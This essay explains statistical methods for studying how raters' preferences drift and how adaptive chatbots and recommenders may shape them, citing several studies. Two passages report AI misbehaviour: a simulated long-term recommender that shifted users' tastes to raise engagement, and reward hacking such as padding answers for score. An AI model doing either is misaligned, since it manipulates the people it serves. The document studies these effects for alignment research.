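A selection model estimates two equations together, one for the outcome and one for staying in the study. Wise and Hausman (1979), in *Attrition Bias in Experimental and Panel Data*, developed such a model for an experiment with guaranteed incomes in Gary, Indiana. Ziliak and Kniesner (1996), in *The Importance of Sample Attrition in Life Cycle Labor Supply Estimation*, explain that high earners in the treatment group had less reason to stay because they received no payments. The worry was that the people who left might have earned more for reasons nobody had recorded.

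For a rater panel, let y be the change in a rater's score for short replies, and suppose that

y = βx + ε, and the rater stays if γz + v > 0.

Here x and z are recorded facts, and ε and v are the unrecorded influences on changing and on staying. If v has a standard normal distribution and ε is related to it in a straight line, the average of ε among stayers is

c · φ(γz) / Φ(γz),

where φ is the height of the normal curve, Φ is the area under it to the left, and c is the covariance between ε and v. The analyst estimates the staying equation first, then adds the ratio to the outcome equation and estimates c. If c is zero, leaving has nothing to do with unrecorded influences on change.

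The selection model's results depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve unless z includes a variable that affects whether raters stay but not their preferences. A developer can create such a variable by randomly varying the bonus. Suppose that with a small bonus, 600 of 1,000 raters return and 72 of them have changed their preferences (12%), while with a large bonus, 900 of 1,000 return and 126 have changed (14%). The larger bonus brought in another 300 raters, of whom 54 (18%) had changed. Raters who were harder to keep therefore changed more often, provided that the money didn't affect anyone's preferences or drive anyone away. The selection model extends this pattern to the 100 raters who left despite the large bonus.

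Drop-out sometimes makes little difference to the results. In the Gary experiment, the estimated effect of the payments did not change once the model allowed for drop-out. Ziliak and Kniesner also found that drop-out hardly affected their estimates of how men's working hours respond to wages, because their method compared each man with himself, which removes any permanent difference between stayers and leavers. Similarly, if the people in a rater panel who like long replies are more likely to leave but no more likely to change their preferences, drop-out won't distort the estimate of preference drift. But a reward model trained on the later wave will still be wrong, because its training data will include too few people who like long replies.

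### Assuming nothing

An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything about the leavers can calculate worst-case bounds. If a share r of the raters return and a share p of those have changed, the true share lies between

rp and rp + (1 − r),

depending on whether none or all of the leavers changed. For the 70 changes among 600 returning raters, this gives a range from 7% to 47%.

The width of the range is the share of people who left. It is less than 9 points in Kirk and colleagues' panel, but 67 points in Keswani and colleagues' kidney panel, even for people who completed three sessions. Of the 404 people analysed in the kidney panel, 153 (38%) were unstable on both measures. If all 1,227 had come back and the cut-offs had stayed the same, the figure could have been anywhere from 12% to 80%. The true value is probably far from both ends, but the calculation shows how much any statement about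 the full group depends on the missing people being like the rest.

Even 9% drop-out could in principle shift the difference between two of Kirk and colleagues' groups by about 9 points either way on a scale from 0 to 100, which is more than several of the effects they report. But a shift that large would require everyone who left one group to have scored 100 and everyone who left the other to have scored 0. The results also held up when Kirk and colleagues repeated their main analyses with inverse-probability weights.

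### When the researcher removes people

Quality control removes raters just as drop-out does, except that the researcher decides who goes. Some checks are easy to defend. In Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, one of the two patients would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. It's hard to imagine a considered moral view that favours that patient. Kirk and colleagues screened people for attention before assigning them to a chatbot, so the screening could not cause differences between the groups.

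Other exclusion rules are more likely to bias the results. Keswani and colleagues also deleted answers whose response time was more than two standard deviations from the mean. If people took longer over their unusual answers, as they did in Boerstler and colleagues' study, deleting very slow answers removed a disproportionate number of the unusual ones and made people look more consistent than they were.

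In the kidney panel, a filter for inconsistent raters would remove people who weighed many features or found the choices difficult, along with the careless ones. It would probably also remove more older people and people with less schooling, whose survey answers tend to be less reliable. Such filtering can change what the data seem to show. When Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the more consistent half of their raters, 17 of 150 majority verdicts flipped.

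Removing raters who contradict themselves also exaggerates how strongly people feel. Suppose half the raters choose the short reply 90% of the time, and the other half are indifferent and choose it 50% of the time. Together they choose it 70% of the time, a gap of 0.85 in log-odds. If a filter removes the indifferent raters for contradicting themselves, the gap becomes 2.20, and the AI system learns to write short replies for everyone, including people who don't care.

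In a study of preference drift, filtering raters for consistency between waves removes the people whose preferences changed, who are the ones the study is meant to detect. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, removing anyone who changed six or more of their ten answers would exclude 74 of the 75 people who had really switched. The remaining raters would appear to have almost perfectly stable preferences.

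A developer who filters out raters still has their answers, unlike someone studying drop-out, and can easily train the reward model with and without those answers to see which scores change. Easy comparisons test for carelessness better than close ones. On the easiest items, people went against their usual answer only about 1% of the time in Boerstler and colleagues' studies and about 6% of the time in the larger kidney panel, so a rater who keeps contradicting themselves on such items is probably not reading. A rater who wavers only on close calls may be reading carefully and find the two replies about equally good, which a reward model should learn.

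## How can an AI's effect on preferences be estimated when the AI adapts to the person?

Suppose nobody drops out of a panel study, and the people who had the warmest conversations with a chatbot end up preferring warm replies. The chatbot may have caused that preference, or, if it adapts to its users, it may have been warmer to people who already liked warmth.

Both can happen in turn. A warm session leads someone to like warmth, the software picks this up and makes the next session warm, and that session may strengthen the taste further. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express the first half of this loop as a transition rule,

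P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

where a is the AI's action, θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and s is everything else about the situation. The AI's action at one step helps to determine the preferences with which the person judges the next. An adaptive AI closes the loop by basing its next action on what it has inferred about θ.

The AI's effect is hard to estimate because liking warmth is both a result of earlier exposure and a cause of later exposure. A factor that changes over time and affects both later exposure and the outcome produces time-varying confounding. If earlier exposure also affects that factor, the result is what Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls "treatment-confounder feedback", and the book shows that the usual ways of adjusting for a confounder then fail.

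### Two wrong answers

Imagine 2,000 people who each have two sessions with a chatbot and then choose between a warm reply and a neutral one. The first session is warm for 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and neutral for the rest. Afterwards, 60% of the warm group and 40% of the neutral group like warmth. In the second session, the chatbot is warm with probability 0.8 for people who like warmth and 0.2 for everyone else. Whatever the style of their second session, people who like warmth then choose the warm reply 70% of the time, and the rest choose it 30% of the time.

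The developer wants to know how much more often people would choose the warm reply if everybody had two warm sessions than if nobody had any. With two warm sessions, 60% would like warmth, so the share choosing the warm reply would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. With none, it would be 46%, so the true effect is 8 percentage points.

In the raw data, 64% of the 560 people who had two warm sessions chose the warm reply, compared with 36% of the 560 who had none. The difference is 29 points because people were sorted by taste for the second session. In the first group, 86% like warmth, compared with 14% in the second.

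Comparing only people with the same taste removes the effect that the developer wants to measure, because the first session affects the final choice only by changing what people like. Adding liking to a regression does much the same thing. Among people who like warmth, both groups choose the warm reply 70% of the time, and among the rest both choose it 30% of the time, so the difference is zero.

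An analyst could find the 8 points by comparing people by coin-toss result and ignoring the second session, but only because the second session has no effect of its own here. If a warm second session directly raised the chance of choosing the warm reply by 10 points, the true effect of two warm sessions would be 18 points. The coin-toss comparison would give 9 points, adjusting for liking would give 10, and the raw difference would be 39.

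### An effect that isn't there

Adjusting for an intermediate preference can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose half the people are lonely, but nobody has recorded which ones. Without a warm first session, 60% of lonely people and 20% of the others like warmth. A warm session raises these figures to 80% and 40%. In the final choice, lonely people choose the warm reply 70% of the time and the others 30%. That choice depends only on loneliness, so the chatbot has no effect on it.

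Among people who like warmth, those who had a neutral first session are more likely to be lonely (75%) than those who had a warm one (67%), because they came to like warmth without a warm session. The neutral-session group therefore chooses the warm reply more often. The same difference appears among people who don't like warmth. An analyst who adjusts for liking would conclude that warm sessions *reduce* the taste for warm replies by about 3 points.

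*Causal Inference* illustrates this with an invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV. The first treatment affects patients' CD4 count, a measure of the immune system, and doctors are more likely to give the second treatment to patients with a low count. Neither treatment affects the final health score. But in a raw comparison, two treatments appear to lower the score by 13.3 points, and they still appear to lower it by 8 points when the comparison is between patients with the same CD4 count.

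### Weighting by the chance of the second exposure

The solution is to use liking to calculate inverse-probability weights, like those that correct for drop-out, and then compare the groups without adjusting for liking. Each person's weight is one divided by the probability, given their liking, of the style they got in the second session. In the original example, each person in the always-warm group counts as 1.25 people if they like warmth and as 5 if they don't. These weights are reversed in the never-warm group.

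| | Like warmth | Don't like warmth | Choose the warm reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm, as observed | 480 | 80 | 64% |
| Never warm, as observed | 80 | 480 | 36% |
| Always warm, weighted | 600 | 400 | 54% |
| Never warm, weighted | 400 | 600 | 46% |

The weighted difference is 8 points, which is correct. Weighting undoes the sorting in the second session but keeps the change in taste that the first session caused. It is also correct in the two variations above, giving 18 points when the second session has its own effect and zero when only loneliness matters. On the Bradley-Terry scale, two warm sessions raise the warm reply's score relative to the neutral one by 0.32, whereas the raw data give 1.18.

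The correction can also reverse a conclusion in real data. HIV patients taking the drug zidovudine had a death rate 3.6 times that of patients not taking it, largely because sicker patients were more likely to get the drug. Adjusting for health at the start of the study reduced the ratio to 2.3. Weighting for changes in CD4 count during the study reduced it to 0.7, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.0.

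### Marginal structural models

Two sessions give four possible sequences of warm and neutral, and an analyst can estimate the result of each one separately. Twenty sessions give over a million sequences, far more than there are people in any panel. Robins, Hernán and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, deal with this by assuming a simple relationship between the sequence and the outcome, such as

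logit P(Yₐ = 1) = β₀ + β₁ · cum(a).

Here a is a full sequence of exposures, cum(a) is the number of warm sessions in it, and Yₐ is 1 if a person would choose the warm reply after that sequence. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is the score gap that produces p in a Bradley-Terry model. The marginal structural model is "structural" because it describes what would happen if everyone had the sequence a, including people who actually had a different one. It is "marginal" because it describes the average over everyone and leaves out their changing preferences, which are used only to compute the weights.

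To estimate β₁, the analyst fits an ordinary logistic regression to the observed choices and weights each person by

w = ∏ₖ 1 / P(Aₖ | earlier exposures, recorded history up to k).

Aₖ is the style the person got in session k, and the product runs over all sessions. If people drop out, the analyst multiplies the product by a weight for staying in the panel.

These products can become enormous. Someone who gets the less likely style in ten sessions running, with a probability of 0.2 each time, would count as nearly ten million people. Robins and colleagues therefore recommend stabilised weights,

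sw = ∏ₖ P(Aₖ | earlier exposures) / P(Aₖ | earlier exposures, recorded history up to k).

If the chatbot ignored people's preferences, the numerator and denominator would be equal and everyone would have a weight of 1. In the example, 56% of people whose first session was warm also had a warm second session, so the weights in the always-warm group fall from 1.25 and 5 to 0.7 and 2.8. The second weight is still four times the first because both have the same numerator. Stabilising therefore doesn't help when an analyst estimates each sequence separately, but it does help when a model pools different sequences, as the formula with cum(a) does.

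That formula also assumes that only the number of warm sessions matters, but in the example only the first session has any effect. The model would still estimate a difference of 8 points between two warm sessions and none, but it would wrongly predict that a single warm session has the same effect whether it comes first or second. An analyst can check for this by adding a separate term for recent sessions and testing whether it improves the fit.

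*Estimate Time-Varying Exposure Effects via Ensemble Learning-based Marginal Structural Model* (2025) applies the method to adolescents' sleep and cognition. It compares getting enough sleep at both of two time points with getting enough at neither, a contrast like always-warm against never-warm. Its model of who sleeps enough includes earlier test scores as well as the usual confounders, because those scores can affect later ones. The equivalent in a rater panel would be people's earlier choices.

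### The g-formula

There is another way to get the 8 points, which models people's preferences instead of the chatbot's decisions. For two sessions, the g-formula is

P(Yₐ = 1) = Σₗ P(Y = 1 | A₀ = a₀, L = l, A₁ = a₁) · P(L = l | A₀ = a₀),

where A₀ and A₁ are the styles of the two sessions and L is whether the person likes warmth after the first. For two warm sessions, this gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, and for two neutral ones 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46%. Ordinary adjustment compares people as if the same share liked warmth in both groups. The g-formula uses the share that each kind of first session would produce.

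With more sessions, the analyst computes the formula by simulation. The analyst fits a model of how preferences respond to each session and a model of the final choice, then uses them to simulate people going through any sequence of styles. The two methods give identical results when the analyst can count people in every category, as here. With larger datasets they rely on different models, so *Causal Inference* recommends using both. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the models is wrong.

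Both methods can also evaluate an adaptive rule, which may be closer to what a developer plans to release. In the version where a warm second session adds 10 points, 60% of people will choose the warm reply if the chatbot starts warm and stays warm only for people who like it, compared with 64% if it is always warm and 46% if it never is. To estimate the 60% by weighting, the analyst uses people whose second session happened to follow the rule. Only the original weights work here, because the stabilised ones give biased results for rules that depend on people's preferences.

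### What the analyst has to assume

These methods need three main assumptions. First, there must be no unmeasured confounders at any step, which means that among people with the same recorded history, the next exposure is unrelated to what they would go on to choose. Second, every exposure must be possible whatever a person's history (positivity). Third, if the analyst estimates the exposure probabilities, the model for them must be correct.

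Data can't prove that every confounder was recorded. In medicine this assumption is always doubtful, because a doctor may react to something about the patient that nobody wrote down. A chatbot's developer has less reason for doubt, because software chooses the style and can record every input to that choice.

Analysts need a record of what the software used, because asking people about their preferences is a poor substitute. Suppose the chatbot responds to people's actual liking as before, but the analyst knows that liking only from a single survey answer that is wrong 18% of the time. Weighting by that answer reduces the estimate only from 29 points to 23, when the true effect is 8. Weighting by the chatbot's own probabilities would avoid this error.

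The advantage disappears if users choose the style themselves. Someone may turn on a "friendly" setting because of a bad mood that also affects their later choice. Raters may also use other chatbots, which the developer's logs don't show. According to *Causal Inference*, past exposure is a confounder, so errors in recording it can make later exposure appear to have an effect when it has none. "Warm" must also mean the same thing throughout the study, so a model update halfway through could be a problem.

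Small errors in the exposure model can also affect the estimate. If the chatbot gave people the style they like 80% of the time but the analyst assumes 70%, the weighted estimate is 18 points. Robins and colleagues show that a wrong model for the numerator of a stabilised weight doesn't bias the result, so only the denominator has to be right.

### When the AI always gives people what they like

Many personalised systems have no randomness. Suppose that in the second session the chatbot is always warm to people who like warmth and never warm to the others. Everyone with two warm sessions then likes warmth, and 70% of them choose the warm reply. Those with no warm sessions dislike warmth or are indifferent to it, and 30% of them choose the warm reply. The raw difference rises to 40 points, and weighting can't correct it. The 400 people who had a warm first session but don't like warmth had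 no chance of a second, so their weight would be 1 / 0. More data from this system wouldn't help, because it would never include such people having a second warm session.

Robins and colleagues warn against using marginal structural models when some group has no chance of being exposed. In one of their examples, a study of workers exposed to an industrial chemical, workers who are off sick are never exposed, so weighting cannot estimate how exposure would have affected them. The g-formula can still give an estimate if the analyst extrapolates from a fitted model to cases that never occurred, but the estimate then depends on the model.

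A developer can fix this by having the chatbot choose the style at random in some sessions and logging the probabilities. If the chatbot tosses a coin in 10% of sessions and otherwise follows the person's taste, people who like warmth get it with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.05. Only 5% of second sessions then use the style the person likes less. But in the always-warm group, 20 people who don't prefer warmth have to represent all 400 such people, so the group of 590 gives only as much precision as 116 equally weighted people. Under the original rule, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a group of 560 gives as much precision as 364 equally weighted people, but the chatbot uses the less-liked style in 20% of second sessions.

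The log has to record the probability with which the chatbot chose each style, as well as the style itself. The analyst then doesn't need to model the chatbot's behaviour, so the assumption of a correct exposure model is satisfied by design. The assumption of no unmeasured confounders also holds for the chatbot's choices, because it picked styles at random with probabilities that depended only on recorded facts. An older design gives each person one randomly chosen style throughout. This avoids time-varying confounding, but it doesn't show how an adaptive AI affects preferences.

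### Estimates from recommender systems

Researchers have studied these loops more in recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or articles to show people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed. They trained a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had picked, to learn how preferences change from one step to the next. They then simulated the same users with a new recommender. This resembles the g-formula because it models how preferences respond to exposure, then simulates people under a sequence of exposures they never had.

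All the users were simulated, which let the researchers compare the predictions with the truth. The data were 10,000 histories of ten steps each, collected under a mixture of recommenders. Simulated users with certain tastes chose more predictably and were easier to please, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another to maximise it over the long term. They scored each chosen item by the user's preferences at the time, by the user's original preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations.

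| Preferences used for scoring | Step-by-step recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender, as the network estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 2.05 |

The long-term recommender did best by users' current preferences because it had changed what they wanted. The items they picked had no value by their original preferences. The network considerably underestimated this shift, and in the last two rows it got the sign wrong. It was better at ranking recommenders. When Carroll and colleagues trained another long-term recommender with a penalty for such shifts, the network correctly gave it a higher total over the three measures than the version without a penalty (14.87 against 8.91, when the true totals were 16.05 and 6.33). A developer could therefore use such a model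 with more confidence to choose between two systems than to estimate how far either one shifts people's preferences.

The approach also needs a correct model of how people choose given their preferences. It needs records from varied recommenders too, which is a looser form of the requirement that every exposure be possible. Random recommendations are themselves an exposure, although the researchers call the shifts under them "natural". Subtracting those shifts therefore shows how two systems differ, but not what people would prefer without either system.

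Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, use exposure weights for a different purpose, to correct for feedback loops. Suppose one user likes drama and horror, another likes drama and science fiction, and the system happens to show drama to both. Both rate it highly, so the system keeps showing them drama and wrongly infers that their tastes are the same, even though neither user's preferences have changed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) also notes that feedback can bias a recommender even if preferences are static.

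Krauth and colleagues weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system would recommend that item, given its current estimate of the user's preferences. They need to adjust only for that estimate, because past ratings affect recommendations only through it. In simulations, this improved the recommendations more than earlier corrections did.

However, their method does not measure influence on preferences. In their causal diagram, a user's true preferences affect every rating, but recommendations never affect the preferences. They mention that the model could let preferences vary with time, but this would still not represent recommendations as a cause of the change. They point out that real recommenders often violate positivity, for instance by never showing the same item twice. Their workaround assumes that a user would respond to an item the same way at any time, which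 is what a study of preference change has to test.

Estimates from real people are harder to get. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) models familiar effects, such as people coming to like what they see often, but leaves fitting these models to real data for future work. It warns that if users' preferences are changing, estimates of the items' own characteristics may be biased too.

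### Causal methods for preference data

Recent work on reward models uses causal inference mostly to explain why the models fail on new kinds of text. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the prompt and the two replies as an exposure and the rater's choice as the outcome. If people write their own prompts, their goals can affect both what they ask and which reply they prefer. A doctor may ask technical questions and also prefer technical answers, so a reward model could wrongly learn that everyone who asks such a question wants a technical answer.

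Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a dataset in which some raters judged how helpful replies were and others judged how harmless they were. When each group had judged only its own type of prompt, three different reward models scored just under 55% on the other type, where guessing would give 50%. Positivity failed here, as it does under deterministic personalisation, because the data contained no examples of one group judging the other's prompts. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts across the groups. Two of the three models had designs based on causal reasoning, which helped when there was some overlap but couldn't make up for having none. The researchers recommend assigning prompts and replies at random.

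Two papers address reward hacking, in which an AI system learns to get high scores without giving people what they want, for example by writing longer answers. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes it to reward models that learn from surface features such as length and confident tone. It proposes instrumental variables, a method that uses variation in the replies unrelated to the hidden influences on raters' choices. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that a reward model designed on causal principles raised the final system's accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.5% for familiar types and 1.1% for unfamiliar ones.

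None of this work applies marginal structural models or the g-formula to a panel of reward-model raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's framework treats every comparison as an independent draw, so it does not account for a rater's earlier exposure. The recommender studies account for earlier exposure but test their methods on simulated users.

A panel study could estimate an adaptive chatbot's effect on preferences if it logged the probability of each choice the chatbot made and gave raters the same items after each stage. The chatbot's adaptation would have to be mild. Suppose it chooses between two styles in each of 20 sessions, and the analyst weights each person by the product, over all sessions, of one half divided by the probability of the style the chatbot used. If the chatbot uses the style a person likes with probability 0.8, the weights vary so much that the effective sample size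 falls by a factor of about 7,500, which would make a panel of 2,000 people useless. With a probability of 0.6, it falls by a factor of only 2.3, and the same panel would be worth about 880 people.

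## How do people's judgements of an AI change after weeks of use?

In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned British adults to chatbots with different levels of warmth. Each person's chatbot stayed equally warm throughout, which made its effect easier to estimate than if it had adapted to them. At first, people found the warm chatbots much more engaging than the cold ones, but most of that advantage had disappeared by the end of the month.

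### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The 2,028 people who signed up agreed to 20 conversations of five to ten minutes each with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model. The researchers set the model's warmth with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its internal calculations. With the vector at full strength, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as if it wanted to get closer to the user. When the researchers subtracted the vector, the model became formal and impersonal. Kirk and colleagues call the warm end of this scale "relationship-seeking".

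They used five strengths, from −1 to +1, with about 400 people at each. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Below, "warm" means the two positive strengths and "cold" the two negative ones. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold, averaged over the month | Change during the month |
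|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap narrowed from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm chatbots |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm chatbots |

Engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, which narrowed the gap between them. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to warmth and grew to like the colder style.

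Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so the narrowing is good evidence that the two styles affect ratings differently over time. The separate trends are harder to interpret because everyone was also getting used to the study. If boredom with the daily task lowered all ratings by 0.1 points per session, the warm style itself would have lowered them by only 0.07 points per session, and the cold style would have raised them by 0.29.

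People liked warmth best at a strength of +0.5, and full strength put them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models from 2023 to 2025 for the same behaviour. The median 2025 model scored about +0.28, fairly close to the level people liked best.

Ratings also depended on the topic of conversation. At first, people found emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but this difference fell by 0.22 points per session. By the twentieth session, emotional conversations were about 1.6 points less engaging on the fitted straight line. Their helpfulness ratings fell even faster relative to political conversations, by 0.28 points per session. Kirk and colleagues write that people tire of an AI's pleasant qualities while their view of its usefulness stays the same, but this is true only of the comparison between warm and cold chatbots, not the one between emotional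 and political conversations.

### Would data from a single session overvalue warmth?

Kirk and colleagues argue that AI developers typically train on preferences from single interactions, when warmth is most appealing, and so overestimate how much people will approve of it later. But the researchers didn't train a reward model, and participants in their four-week trial rated one chatbot at a time rather than choosing between two. The only preference rankings came from a separate one-session study of 297 people, which the researchers used to check that the steering worked.

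We can roughly estimate what the ratings would mean for a reward model by assuming a value for the missing standard deviation. Suppose that a person's ratings of a warm and a cold chatbot vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 20 points. The warm chatbot would then get the higher rating 65% of the time with the first session's 11-point gap, and 56% of the time with the later 4-point gap. Its lead on the Bradley-Terry scale would fall from 0.62 to 0.23, so a reward model trained on the first session would overstate the later lead by a factor of nearly three.

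However, both models would still favour warmth. If the penalty for straying from the starting point has a strength of 0.1, as in the earlier illustration, the first model would multiply the odds of a warm reply by about 500 and the second by about 10. Waiting a month to collect the ratings would weaken the push towards warmth but not reverse it.

People's preferences between the two styles may also not have converged at all. Someone who has talked only to a cold chatbot for a month may start to judge it against other cold conversations, and so give it a higher score. They might still pick the warm reply if they saw both side by side. The researchers could have checked this by having everyone compare a few pairs of warm and cold replies in the first and last sessions.

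Whether a reward model overvalues warmth also depends on the question raters answer. Warm chatbots had almost no advantage in helpfulness, and this didn't clearly change over the month. If developers ask which reply is more helpful, these results give little reason to expect the problem. If they ask which reply people like more, there is more reason to worry. Kirk and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2025 language models became warmer by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and suggest that training on short-term preferences may be the reason. Developers may also have made their models warmer on purpose.

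### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking each day by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting each Friday by how sad people were that the week's conversations had finished.

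This sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, but mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. The wording of the question stayed the same while what people were judging changed, as with the survey question about confidence in the executive branch. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a bigger loss rather than a stronger attachment.

The wish for future AI companionship is better evidence. People answered this question before and after the month, and those with warm chatbots ended 5.8 points higher than those with cold ones, adjusted for their first answers. In the companion study, where people had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and could easily have been chance. Both studies randomly assigned people to warm or cold chatbots, but people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or twenty.

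The same limitation applies to a test of what people would do. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. After a month, 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice those in the single-conversation study, which implies that about 28% said goodbye there. In the month-long study, people with warm chatbots weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. Those with the coldest chatbots said goodbye unusually often, and 16% of them felt worse about the chatbot afterwards.

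Kirk and colleagues also fitted a trend in liking and a trend in wanting to each person's answers:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The study describes the 23.0% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. But wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would be in this group by chance. The observed figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking counts as much as a large one. Someone whose liking has fallen may still like the chatbot a great deal.

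The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The difference was about one more for every 11 people when comparing those who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to those who had political conversations with a cold one. The extra wanting didn't seem to come from any lasting benefit, since warm and cold chatbots led to about the same emotional and social health after a month.

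### Who people would turn to

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second month-long trial, run with OpenAI, in which people also came to want more from an AI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

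| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The bottom row shows only net change. Shi and colleagues don't report how many individuals changed their answer about choosing an AI, but we can work out from their significance test that about 28% did, with 17% moving towards AI and 11% away. Some of these people were probably just answering inconsistently, but we can't tell how many because the trial didn't repeat the question after a short interval.

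The first column gives reason for caution, because people gave these answers before the month of conversations, when the three groups should have been at about the same level. If the groups were of similar size, chance would produce a gap as wide as 31.6% against 20.2% well under 1% of the time. The gap is probably due to exclusions, since the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and most of the rest had missed tasks or surveys. People who were already open to confiding in an AI may have been more willing to keep up a month of personal conversations. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the first answers, but the people left in each group may have differed in other ways too.

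They also ran two shorter experiments in which 944 people, after exclusions, discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Before the conversation, 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group chose the AI. Afterwards, 70% of the AI group and 46% of the human group would choose an AI next time. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again, but the AI group's preferences barely changed. Most of the final gap came from people who talked to a human and then became more willing to choose one.

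Smaller studies have produced mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier five-week study in which 89 people who used a chatbot socially every day became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. They also came to like spending time with other people more. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), users of the companion service Character.AI who interacted with it more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it later, as we would expect if they had liked it more all along.

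### Rating the same answer two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* had people judge the same conversation twice, whereas people in these trials judged a chatbot after many conversations. Eight people installed BITE, a browser extension that showed them a rating form soon after they talked to a chatbot. If they later opened an email that was on the same topic as the conversation and shared enough words with it, the extension showed them the conversation again and let them revise their ratings. In two weeks it recorded 182 conversations, mostly about homework. People rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

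| Quality | Raised | Lowered | Average change on a five-point scale | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

People mostly became more critical, but the p-values need careful interpretation. Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, which should give a p-value far below 0.001 if each rating counts separately. The reported 0.068 matches the test's result for only four drops, so the researchers may have averaged each person's ratings first, which would be sensible but would leave very little data. The result for trust would also not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities.

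Noise could also explain some of the downward shift. A first rating of five out of five can't go up, so if people start near the top of the scale, careless answers alone will produce more drops than rises. Asking people to rate a conversation again after a few minutes would have shown how large this effect was, but this wasn't done. The second form also asked people whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to find fault.

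The interviews are better evidence that some of the revisions were real. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful, but needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than expected. The recipe wasn't from one of the rated conversations. Revisions went up as well as down. A participant who read several papers after discussing a school project raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy.

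### New information or new values?

The participant who had passed on the wrong policy presumably had new information and the same values as before. To see why the difference matters for a reward model, take a rater who scores a reply as

score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × friendliness,

where accuracy and friendliness are what the rater *believes* about the reply, from 0 to 1, and the weights are how much the rater cares about each. With weights of 2 and 1, a reply that seems 0.9 accurate and 0.5 friendly scores 2.3. If the rater discovers that its accuracy is only 0.3, the score falls to 1.1. The score would fall by the same amount if the rater still believed the reply was accurate but cared only a third as much about accuracy.

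If the next reply really is 0.9 accurate and 0.5 friendly, the rater who discovered an error will give it 2.3, and the rater whose values changed will give it 1.1. For the rater who discovered an error, the developer should correct the old rating and keep the weights. For the rater whose values changed, the old rating was right at the time, but the weights are now out of date. To tell the cases apart, a developer could have people rate new replies with the errors already marked, once at the start and once later.

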